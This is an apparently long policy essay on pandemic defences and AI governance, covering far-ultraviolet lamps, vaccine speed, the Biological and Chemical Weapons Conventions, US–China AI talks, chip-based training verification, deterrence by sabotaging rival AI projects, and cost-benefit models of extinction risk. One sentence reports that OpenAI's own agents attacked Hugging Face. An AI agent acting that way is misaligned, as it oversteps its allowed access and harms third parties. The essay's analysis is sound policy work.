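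It is much less certain that far-ultraviolet lamps prevent illness, because few studies have counted infections among people. Studies of an older kind of ultraviolet lamp have had mixed results. In the 1930s and 1940s, lamps in Philadelphia schools seemed to greatly reduce the spread of measles, but a later study elsewhere found little effect, perhaps because the children also mixed on school buses. A randomized trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could have been due to chance. Far-ultraviolet lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, and researchers have little data on people who spend years under them. Governments could learn a great deal by installing the lamps in randomly chosen schools and care homes and comparing infection rates with those in the others.

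### Stockpiles and fast vaccines

Masks are useful only if a country has them when an outbreak begins. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Buying in an emergency is expensive. A parliamentary committee found that Britain's health department lost three-quarters of the £12 billion it spent on protective equipment in the first year of Covid, through inflated prices and items that did not meet requirements. A stockpile also costs money every year because masks and medicines expire, and a government can cut it to save money without anyone noticing until the next pandemic. Reusable respirators reduce this problem because they last longer.

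Vaccines take longer to deploy than masks but can end an outbreak that other measures only slow. Britain authorized the first widely tested Covid vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and companies have since adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat.

The Ebola outbreak tests that goal. The authorities declared it on 15 May 2026, and the first vaccine designed for the Bundibugyo virus entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, 199 days later, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India developed the vaccine. The trial's first results should come in January 2027.

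Manufacturing did not cause the delay, since the Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses by July, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Azerbaijani site Haqqin. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, has since bought 1.5 million doses to use if the trial succeeds. This is a sensible gamble, because having to discard the doses would do far less harm than waiting months for an effective vaccine to be manufactured. Governments could save more time by testing vaccines for safety before an outbreak, so that only the efficacy trial remains.

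Even 100 days would be too long to wait for a vaccine against the fastest-spreading diseases. If cases double every three days, 33 doublings in 100 days could in theory turn one case into more than eight billion, though the outbreak would run out of people to infect before then. Masks and cleaner air therefore have to slow the disease until a vaccine arrives.

Vaccination also requires raw materials and people willing to be vaccinated. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, quotes Esvelt, who worries that American supplies depend on raw materials from overseas and that the public is losing trust in health agencies. WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that Doctors Without Borders is already asking for the vaccine to be affordable. The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to help with access across countries.

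### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Its £165 million of public money consists of £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

The lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will work with the government's health, animal-health and defence laboratories. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, which reproduces the government's description, lists each company's contribution. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and credits for its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits,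 access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and the British company Basecamp Research will provide biological AI models.

The companies' £200 million is worth less to the lab than the same sum in cash, because credits let researchers run AI models but cannot pay for a laboratory technician or a vaccine trial. The public money is also small compared with the £1.83 billion that the UK government plans to spend on a network of biosecurity centres.

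AI could help most with designing vaccines and finding unusual patterns in sequencing data. The delays in the Ebola outbreak mostly had other causes, such as unsuitable tests, slow transport and the time it takes to run a trial, which faster vaccine design would have done little to fix. The lab's usefulness will therefore depend on whether health agencies can act on what it finds. The opposition's AI spokesman, Ben Spencer, called the wider package that includes the lab a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy, according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*. But Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a clear strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments to study and use AI.

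### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Governments and funders cannot support every protective technology at once. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues offer a way to choose in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which develops Bostrom's idea of delaying dangerous technologies until protective ones are ready. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

- safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as filters do for an AI model;
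- defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as respirators do;
- substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, for example a way to study a disease without using a live virus.

The approach requires knowing which technologies should come before a danger, but not exactly when the danger will arrive. People can be wrong about which should come first, and some technologies can be used for both protection and harm. Harvard Medical School describes EVE-Vax, an AI model that designs viral proteins resembling possible future variants so that researchers can develop vaccines in advance. Knowledge of how a virus might evade immunity could also help an attacker. Air cleaning has no comparable harmful use, which is a good reason to fund it first.

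Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, including air filters, far-ultraviolet light, disease detection and better cybersecurity. He is more wary than Sandbrink and colleagues of letting a central authority hold technologies back, because somebody could capture or abuse that power.

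AI companies now make similar arguments. Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI plan from June 2026 calls for societies to build resilience faster than AI raises risk. Google DeepMind has started a "bioresilience" programme with more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. This work may be valuable, but it also suits companies that would rather sell AI for defence than slow the development of their own models.

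### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for relying on resilience. They compare restrictions on AI to nuclear non-proliferation and expect the restrictions to fail. The methods for building capable models are widely known and the cost of building them keeps falling, so a government would need ever more intrusive controls to keep such models from spreading. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, and a failure at one could then affect everyone.

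They also doubt that a model can reliably recognize misuse. A request to write a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email service can check the sender and links. They therefore want defences close to where the harm would happen. Such defences also help if forecasts about AI prove wrong.

This argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours. The economics newsletter Noahpinion objects that people cannot secure the human body the way they repair software. Esvelt told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that experience with natural diseases is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because "Nature is not trying to kill us".

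In September 2026 Esvelt went further and claimed that vaccines would "reliably fail" against an attacker with a good enough biological design model. He argues, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, that the attacker could produce many variants that evade immunity. Most might not work, but vaccine makers would have to respond to every one that did. He says no such model exists yet, though he thinks some researchers are trying to build one.

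Critics doubt that AI will make this possible soon. The futurist Ramez Naam told Noahpinion that viruses capable of ending civilization would be too difficult even for AI to create. Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, points out that the researchers who designed bacteriophages could train their model on more than 14,000 related genomes, whereas data on the most important traits of human viruses are scarce. A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering takes a middle position in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, arguing that AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent wholly new ones, so the main defence should be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

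The middle position is a better answer to the fear of an unrecognizable supervirus than to Esvelt's point about vaccines, since a modified version of a known virus might be enough to evade one. But "reliably fail" also seems too strong. Covid vaccines became much worse at preventing infection when Omicron appeared, but still prevented many deaths. Vaccines can also protect against relatives of the virus they target. In laboratory tests, antibodies from people given the older Ebola vaccine blocked imitation viruses carrying the Bundibugyo surface protein from entering cells, according to Technology Networks' *Existing Vaccine May Help Counter Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The trial in the Congo should show whether that vaccine also protects people against Bundibugyo. The UK government reports that Cambridge researchers have used AI to design a vaccine meant to cover whole families of viruses. An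 attacker who chose variants to defeat vaccines would still be a harder test for them than Omicron was.

Esvelt's objection applies to vaccines, but not to every kind of resilience. Respirators filter out particles whatever virus they contain, and ventilation helps even if no one has identified the disease. If he is right, governments should spend more on physical protection and rely less on a vaccine arriving in time, as *Delay, Detect, Defend* also recommends.

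The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is then largely about timing. Equipping essential workers and improving the air in millions of buildings would take years, while the abilities of AI models can change within months. Screening DNA orders and limiting access to the most dangerous biological data are imperfect measures, but governments can introduce them sooner, and would need them less once the physical defences were in place. Naam remained sceptical about the danger, but came closer to agreeing with Noahpinion when they discussed practical defences that included both monitoring DNA synthesis and cleaning indoor air.

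## Agreements and deterrence between states

A government can require DNA screening, license laboratories and equip hospitals, but it has little power outside its own borders. Laboratories and companies abroad may work under laxer rules, and an accident or theft there could start a pandemic that spreads worldwide. Some of the most capable attackers are also governments, which don't have to evade their own inspectors.

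States can ban a weapon for everyone by treaty, strike a limited bargain on something both sides want, or deter an attack or a dangerous project by threatening consequences that would outweigh the gains. Each approach depends on *verification*, which means checking what the other parties are doing, and states resist checks that would expose too much.

| Arrangement | What someone has to check | Who could check it | What a state would fear to reveal |
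|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on biological weapons | Whether a laboratory is making weapons or vaccines | Nobody at present; inspectors, if members agreed to have them | Company secrets and weak points in its biodefence |
| Ban on chemical weapons | Stockpiles, their destruction and some industrial chemicals | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Company secrets and undeclared stocks |
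| Human control of military AI | Whether a person approved an attack | Mostly the state itself, from its own records | How its weapons choose targets, and so how to defeat them |
| Limits on AI training | What the chips in large data centres are doing | Inspectors who examine a sample of chips | Its best models and the number of chips it has |
| Sharing of pathogens | Whether countries share samples quickly and manufacturers supply vaccines in return | The World Health Organization (WHO) and partner laboratories | An outbreak that could lead to travel bans |
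| Punishment of attackers | Who made and released the agent | Intelligence agencies, national laboratories and UN investigators | Its informants and the pathogens it keeps |
| Sabotage of a rival's AI project | How close the rival is to a decisive lead | Intelligence agencies | Its access to the rival's computers |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also may not make weapons to deliver them. Because the ban depends on purpose, not on a list of organisms, it already covers new organisms that an AI model might design. But purpose is hard to verify, because the same tank of bacteria could be meant for a vaccine or a weapon.

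The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body, as Prior points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained to the Council in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, but only China voted with it for an inquiry. Members are also supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many do not submit them, and nobody checks the reports that arrive.

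The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty but broke it after signing, expanding its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Foreign scientists who then visited Sverdlovsk found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

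The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites. Russia let visitors into civilian laboratories but kept its main military ones closed, and Russian visitors claimed that American drug-company plants looked suspicious too. The visits ended within a few years.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than any treaty would give them, but they still took four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Trade records helped a great deal, because they showed that Iraq had imported much more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Inspectors can therefore uncover a biological weapons programme, but they need a reason to look in the right place and the authority to keep asking questions.

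### The inspection protocol of 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to check compliance. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted some randomly chosen visits, and a new organization would have investigated suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the administration of President George W. Bush rejected the draft in July 2001. The administration argued that the protocol would not catch violators and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

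The administration had reason to doubt that inspections would catch cheats. Suppose a country has 2,000 laboratories that could hide a weapons project, only one of them does, and inspectors visit 50 at random each year. Their chance of visiting the right one is 2.5% in any year and about 22% over ten years, and they might not recognize what they saw. If intelligence or trade records narrowed the list to 100 laboratories, the yearly chance would rise to 50%. Random visits are a weak check on their own, but the draft also provided for investigations, which could have used such information.

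The worry about secrets extended from commercial information to defensive weapons research. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small plant for producing germs from ordinary commercial equipment, and a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet without a working fuse. Officials said both projects were defensive. A foreign inspector might well have disagreed, and publishing the details to settle the matter would have helped anyone who wanted to copy the projects.

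### The talks that are due to end in December 2026

Members returned to the subject in December 2022, when the treaty's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group. According to the American government's statement (reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*), the group's remit includes compliance, verification, scientific advances, transparency and help for countries under attack. The group must adopt its report by consensus (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025), so one country can block it.

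Most delegates had hoped to finish around the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, but CBW Events, which publishes accounts of the meetings, reports that they could not. After the August 2026 session, they had five negotiating days left. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on a body to review new science, mainly on how often it would report. Delegates still disagreed strongly about trade. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. This dispute predates AI, but it now affects any proposal to restrict biological data or models, since poorer countries may see such limits as another way to hold them back.

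The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and the members' annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December. The Tenth Review Conference, which would consider the group's recommendations, is due in 2027. Members had not set its dates before the August session, CBW Events reports.

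Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian diplomat who chairs the group, told the Indian news agency ANI in December 2025 that the biggest gap in controlling biological weapons was the "international situation" (Asianet Newsable). He meant that delegates bring their governments' wider disputes into the negotiations. If he is right, a better inspection scheme will not be enough to produce an agreement.

At the UN in September 2025, President Trump proposed "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no design, and CBW Events noted that outsiders could not tell where the idea had come from. AI could probably help, because software can read far more trade records, scientific papers and satellite images than a small staff can, and could suggest which few laboratories to inspect. But it would produce false alarms, and a government accused on the basis of its results would ask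 who had trained it and on whose data. Even if the software flagged a laboratory, nobody would have the right under the Biological Weapons Convention to inspect it.

### What chemical inspectors achieved and missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 members (TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*) to declare any chemical weapons they have and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit chemical plants that could contribute to a weapon. The rules let a host cover equipment or documents unrelated to the inspection, which helped companies accept the visits.

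By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. The convention's record is the strongest evidence that states will let foreigners inspect a dual-use industry. But much of its success depended on the stockpiles being bulky and on governments having already decided to give them up, and a biological weapons programme may not need a stockpile.

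The inspectors had much less success with weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but it kept some of its programme and used sarin again in 2017. The new Syrian government is still destroying what was left. In August 2026 it destroyed 42 munitions with the OPCW's help, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all of its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, Britain says, Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, in an attack that led to a woman's death. Russia denies this.

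Britain also accuses Russia of using riot-control chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the treaty forbids, and wants the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The treaty lets any member demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but none is known to have done so. Governments may fear that finding nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

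A state may fail to meet even a public obligation. Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying chemical weapons its army left in China in the Second World War, according to the Chinese delegation quoted in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

### The American and Chinese talks on AI

Two governments can sometimes agree on a narrow matter when 189 cannot. In September 2026 the United States and China announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

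US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a useful start, because a country can explain how it tests a model for biological dangers without handing over the model. The most revealing tests are harder to share because they describe what a dangerous answer looks like.

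Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese state news agency's account was vaguer, reporting Xi as saying that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would go well beyond that, but his account is weaker evidence than a text signed by both sides.

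An outsider could hardly check a promise to keep a human in the decision, because an army could break it with a software change that satellites would not detect. The incident channel requires less trust, but it works only if someone notices the incident and is willing to talk. OpenAI took a week to recognize its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

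Neither country shows much sign of wanting to go much further. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Washington had tightened its chip rules that same week. Xi has called for more international cooperation, but also for the spread of open-source AI, which would make dangerous abilities harder to contain. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

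If states wanted to limit the largest AI training runs, inspectors would have to learn what a data centre's chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched the log. If a secret run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

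The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are. Smuggling has left the number of chips in China uncertain, so inspectors would first have to count them, and China might not want Americans to have an accurate count. Developers would also have to let inspectors repeat parts of the training without giving them a chance to copy the model.

### Autonomous weapons

A larger group of states has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met for a week in Geneva and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules (WFTV, 2026). Government experts will recommend whether the accord should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

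Seven countries had proposed formal negotiations, and in October 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for them. But the convention works by consensus, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. Meyer, whose country was one of the seven, complained that diplomats are "very slow".

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could write a treaty elsewhere, without the countries that object. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, and the ban greatly reduced their use, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. An autonomous weapons ban without those three would leave out the leading developers. Even if they joined, compliance would be difficult to check, because a drone that needs a person's approval to attack may look exactly like one that does not.

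### The missing part of the Pandemic Agreement

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot ratify it until they agree on an annex containing its central bargain. The annex would oblige countries to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, in return for a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement aims for participating manufacturers to give WHO access to 20% of their output in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

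Poorer countries have reason to insist on the second half of the deal. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Reporting an outbreak can also be expensive. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in 2021, many countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa.

Negotiators disagree about who should hold pathogen samples and data and what users must promise. Under an African proposal, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers would have to sign a contract with WHO before using them (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Some delegates reply that companies may find the sequences anyway. In September, members were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and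 what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

The contracts are meant to make the exchange fair, but they could also help with security. A database that records who downloads a sequence, so that a vaccine maker pays what it owes, could support graded access to the most sensitive data. Approvals would have to be quick, because delay is one of the problems the annex is supposed to solve.

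WHO members reported significant progress after two more weeks of talks in November, but they did not finish the annex. They plan further rounds in January, February and March (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)). They hope to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Even if they do, the pandemic agreement would not bind the United States, which has left WHO.

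### Finding out who attacked

When agreements fail, a state may still hold back because it expects punishment. This deterrence requires *attribution*, which means identifying who carried out an attack. An attacker that weighs only gains and losses should hold back if the chance of being identified, multiplied by the loss from punishment, is greater than the gain it expects. If the chance is 20%, the loss must be more than five times the gain.

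Identifying the state behind an attack achieves little unless heavy punishment follows. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack within days, and many countries expelled Russian diplomats. By Britain's account, Russia later poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020 and very probably killed him with another toxin in 2024. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories it linked to the chemicals (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)). These sanctions probably won't deter a government that was willing to accept the earlier penalties.

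Biological attacks are harder to trace. An infection may look natural and spread for weeks before anyone suspects an attack. The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters took seven years, even though the attack was clearly deliberate. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says tracing methods have improved since then but are still not fully ready, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. The commission adds that AI could help investigators but might also design agents that existing methods cannot trace.

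Software can match some engineered DNA to its makers by recognizing their design habits. In a 2020 competition, the best entries ranked the correct laboratory in their top ten about 95% of the time, out of more than 1,000 laboratories. But the scientists who made that DNA had shared their work openly and were not trying to disguise it or frame someone else.

A government that accuses another state also has to convince its allies, and its best evidence may come from a spy it cannot expose. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, which gives other countries a more neutral source of evidence. Reference samples from many national collections would help investigators further, but a state that supplies them reveals which pathogens it holds.

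### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to AI itself. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with a large lead in AI could dominate or disarm its rivals, or lose control of its own systems. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed about to produce such a lead. They might begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and bomb them as a last resort. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its project.

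Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable. States could say in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection to prevent mistaken attacks.

Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act against a rival's AI project. A large data centre is easy to see, but it could be used to train either a slightly better chatbot or a system that gives its owner a decisive lead. Progress may come from a better method, which no satellite can detect. The state could therefore strike too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

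Sabotage may also only delay a program. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places, which is easier than keeping spare centrifuges.

The most worrying objection is that this scheme could cause escalation. It requires a state to attack a nuclear-armed rival that has not attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence requires only retaliation. Fear of sabotage would also give each side a reason to hide or bury its data centres, making its intentions even harder to judge.

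Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly argue that states may be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves, and that clear warnings are safer than surprises. Their paper describes that danger more convincingly than it explains how to avoid it. For the threat of sabotage to be a stable deterrent, the United States and China would need much of the openness about data centres that they have not yet agreed on.

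The threat would also do nothing to limit small biological models, because no rival would see one as an attempt to dominate the world. For these dangers, the paper relies on states keeping chips and powerful models away from terrorists. It argues that rivals could agree to do this because a pandemic would threaten them all.

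## Weighing the benefits against the extreme risks

Most safeguards have drawbacks. DNA suppliers pay staff to review orders, export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, and safety reviews delay research. A government has to decide how much containment is worth these drawbacks, and how to keep as many of the technologies' benefits as it can.

### The break-even rule

A measure is worth its cost if

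yearly reduction in the chance of a catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > yearly cost of the measure

Governments compare deaths with money by using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists this figure for 2025, and the department adjusts it each year for inflation and changes in real income. At that value, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1.42 trillion, before counting illness or lost trade.

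In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 expert survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models had closed weights and strong protection against misuse, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. This reduction of 0.85 percentage points is worth 0.0085 × $1.42 trillion, or about $12 billion a year.

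The table shows what happens if that reduction is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, or if the epidemic is ten times larger.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Yearly value if 100,000 people die | Yearly value if 1 million people die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.085 percentage points | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| 0.85 percentage points | $12 billion | $121 billion |
| 8.5 percentage points | $121 billion | $1.2 trillion |

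Safeguards that cost $500 million a year would be worth having in every row of the table. At $5 billion a year, they would not be worth their cost if the experts' figure were ten times too high and the epidemic killed 100,000 people.

An error of that size is quite possible. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked 77 people how likely a similar outbreak was, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, a two-hundredfold difference. If 0.005% is right, removing the danger completely would be worth only about $70 million a year.

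Averaging the possibilities does not solve the problem. Someone who thinks the three reductions in the table are equally likely should use their average, about 3.1 percentage points, which is worth $45 billion a year. But nearly all of that average comes from the highest figure, so anyone who can get an extreme number into the calculation can justify almost any budget.

Working backwards from the cost is often more useful. A $5 billion programme has to lower the yearly risk of a 100,000-death epidemic by 0.35 percentage points to break even. That is more than the experts' entire baseline risk of 0.3%, so the programme is worth its cost only if AI has already raised the risk, or if the epidemics it prevents would usually be much larger. They might be larger, because the forecast covers any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, including one on the scale of Covid-19.

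The estimated benefit also depends on whose deaths a government counts. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if deaths were proportional to population, Americans would receive only about $0.5 billion of the $12 billion yearly benefit. A country that pays for safeguards by itself therefore has a reason to spend too little, and countries that share the cost can justify spending more.

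### How much risk to accept for faster growth

The break-even rule works for a single measure, but a government may also have to decide whether to allow a technology at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. He assumes that AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

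In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1% yearly risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from the AI, so society should use it. At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss rises to about 12%, which exceeds the gain, and society should not use the AI at all.

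As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the last, so well-being has a ceiling. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

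Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting, with and without medical advances that cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The last two columns cover the case where AI makes consumption unlimited.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
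| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they do not lose value as people get richer and they directly offset the risk of death.

The main weakness of this model is that the risk is fixed, so society can only accept or reject it. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower it. Suppose the risk is 20% now and ten years of research would halve it. With γ at 2 and a halved death rate, 20% is below the 29% limit, so going ahead is better under the model. But if society waited, an extra 0.5% of the population would die each year, roughly 5% in total, while the chance that everyone dies would fall from 20% to 10%. If the two kinds of loss count equally, waiting is better, even though the original risk was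 acceptable.

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people consider extinction worse. The effect of giving more weight to future generations depends on whether AI extends lives. With γ at 3 and unlimited consumption, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk to 0.9% if AI does not extend lives, but raises it to 91% if it does. Part of the reason is that, with birth rates held constant, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. A result that changes so much with one assumption is a poor guide to policy, but it helps identify which assumptions people should debate.

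This model also assumes that the benefits can't be separated from the risk. But DNA screening might remove some of the risk while keeping most of the medical benefit, which would be better than any choice in the table.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's American GDP per head. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $300 billion, is justified in most of his cases, even when he gives no weight to future generations. The main exceptions are cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

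His comparison is with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He is probably right that spending should rise, but how much it should rise depends on how far the money would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. His central case assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. AI safety research may also be unable to use hundreds of billions of dollars well.

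### When slower adoption is better

A government can also let people adopt a technology gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and then some industries will be unable to switch back.

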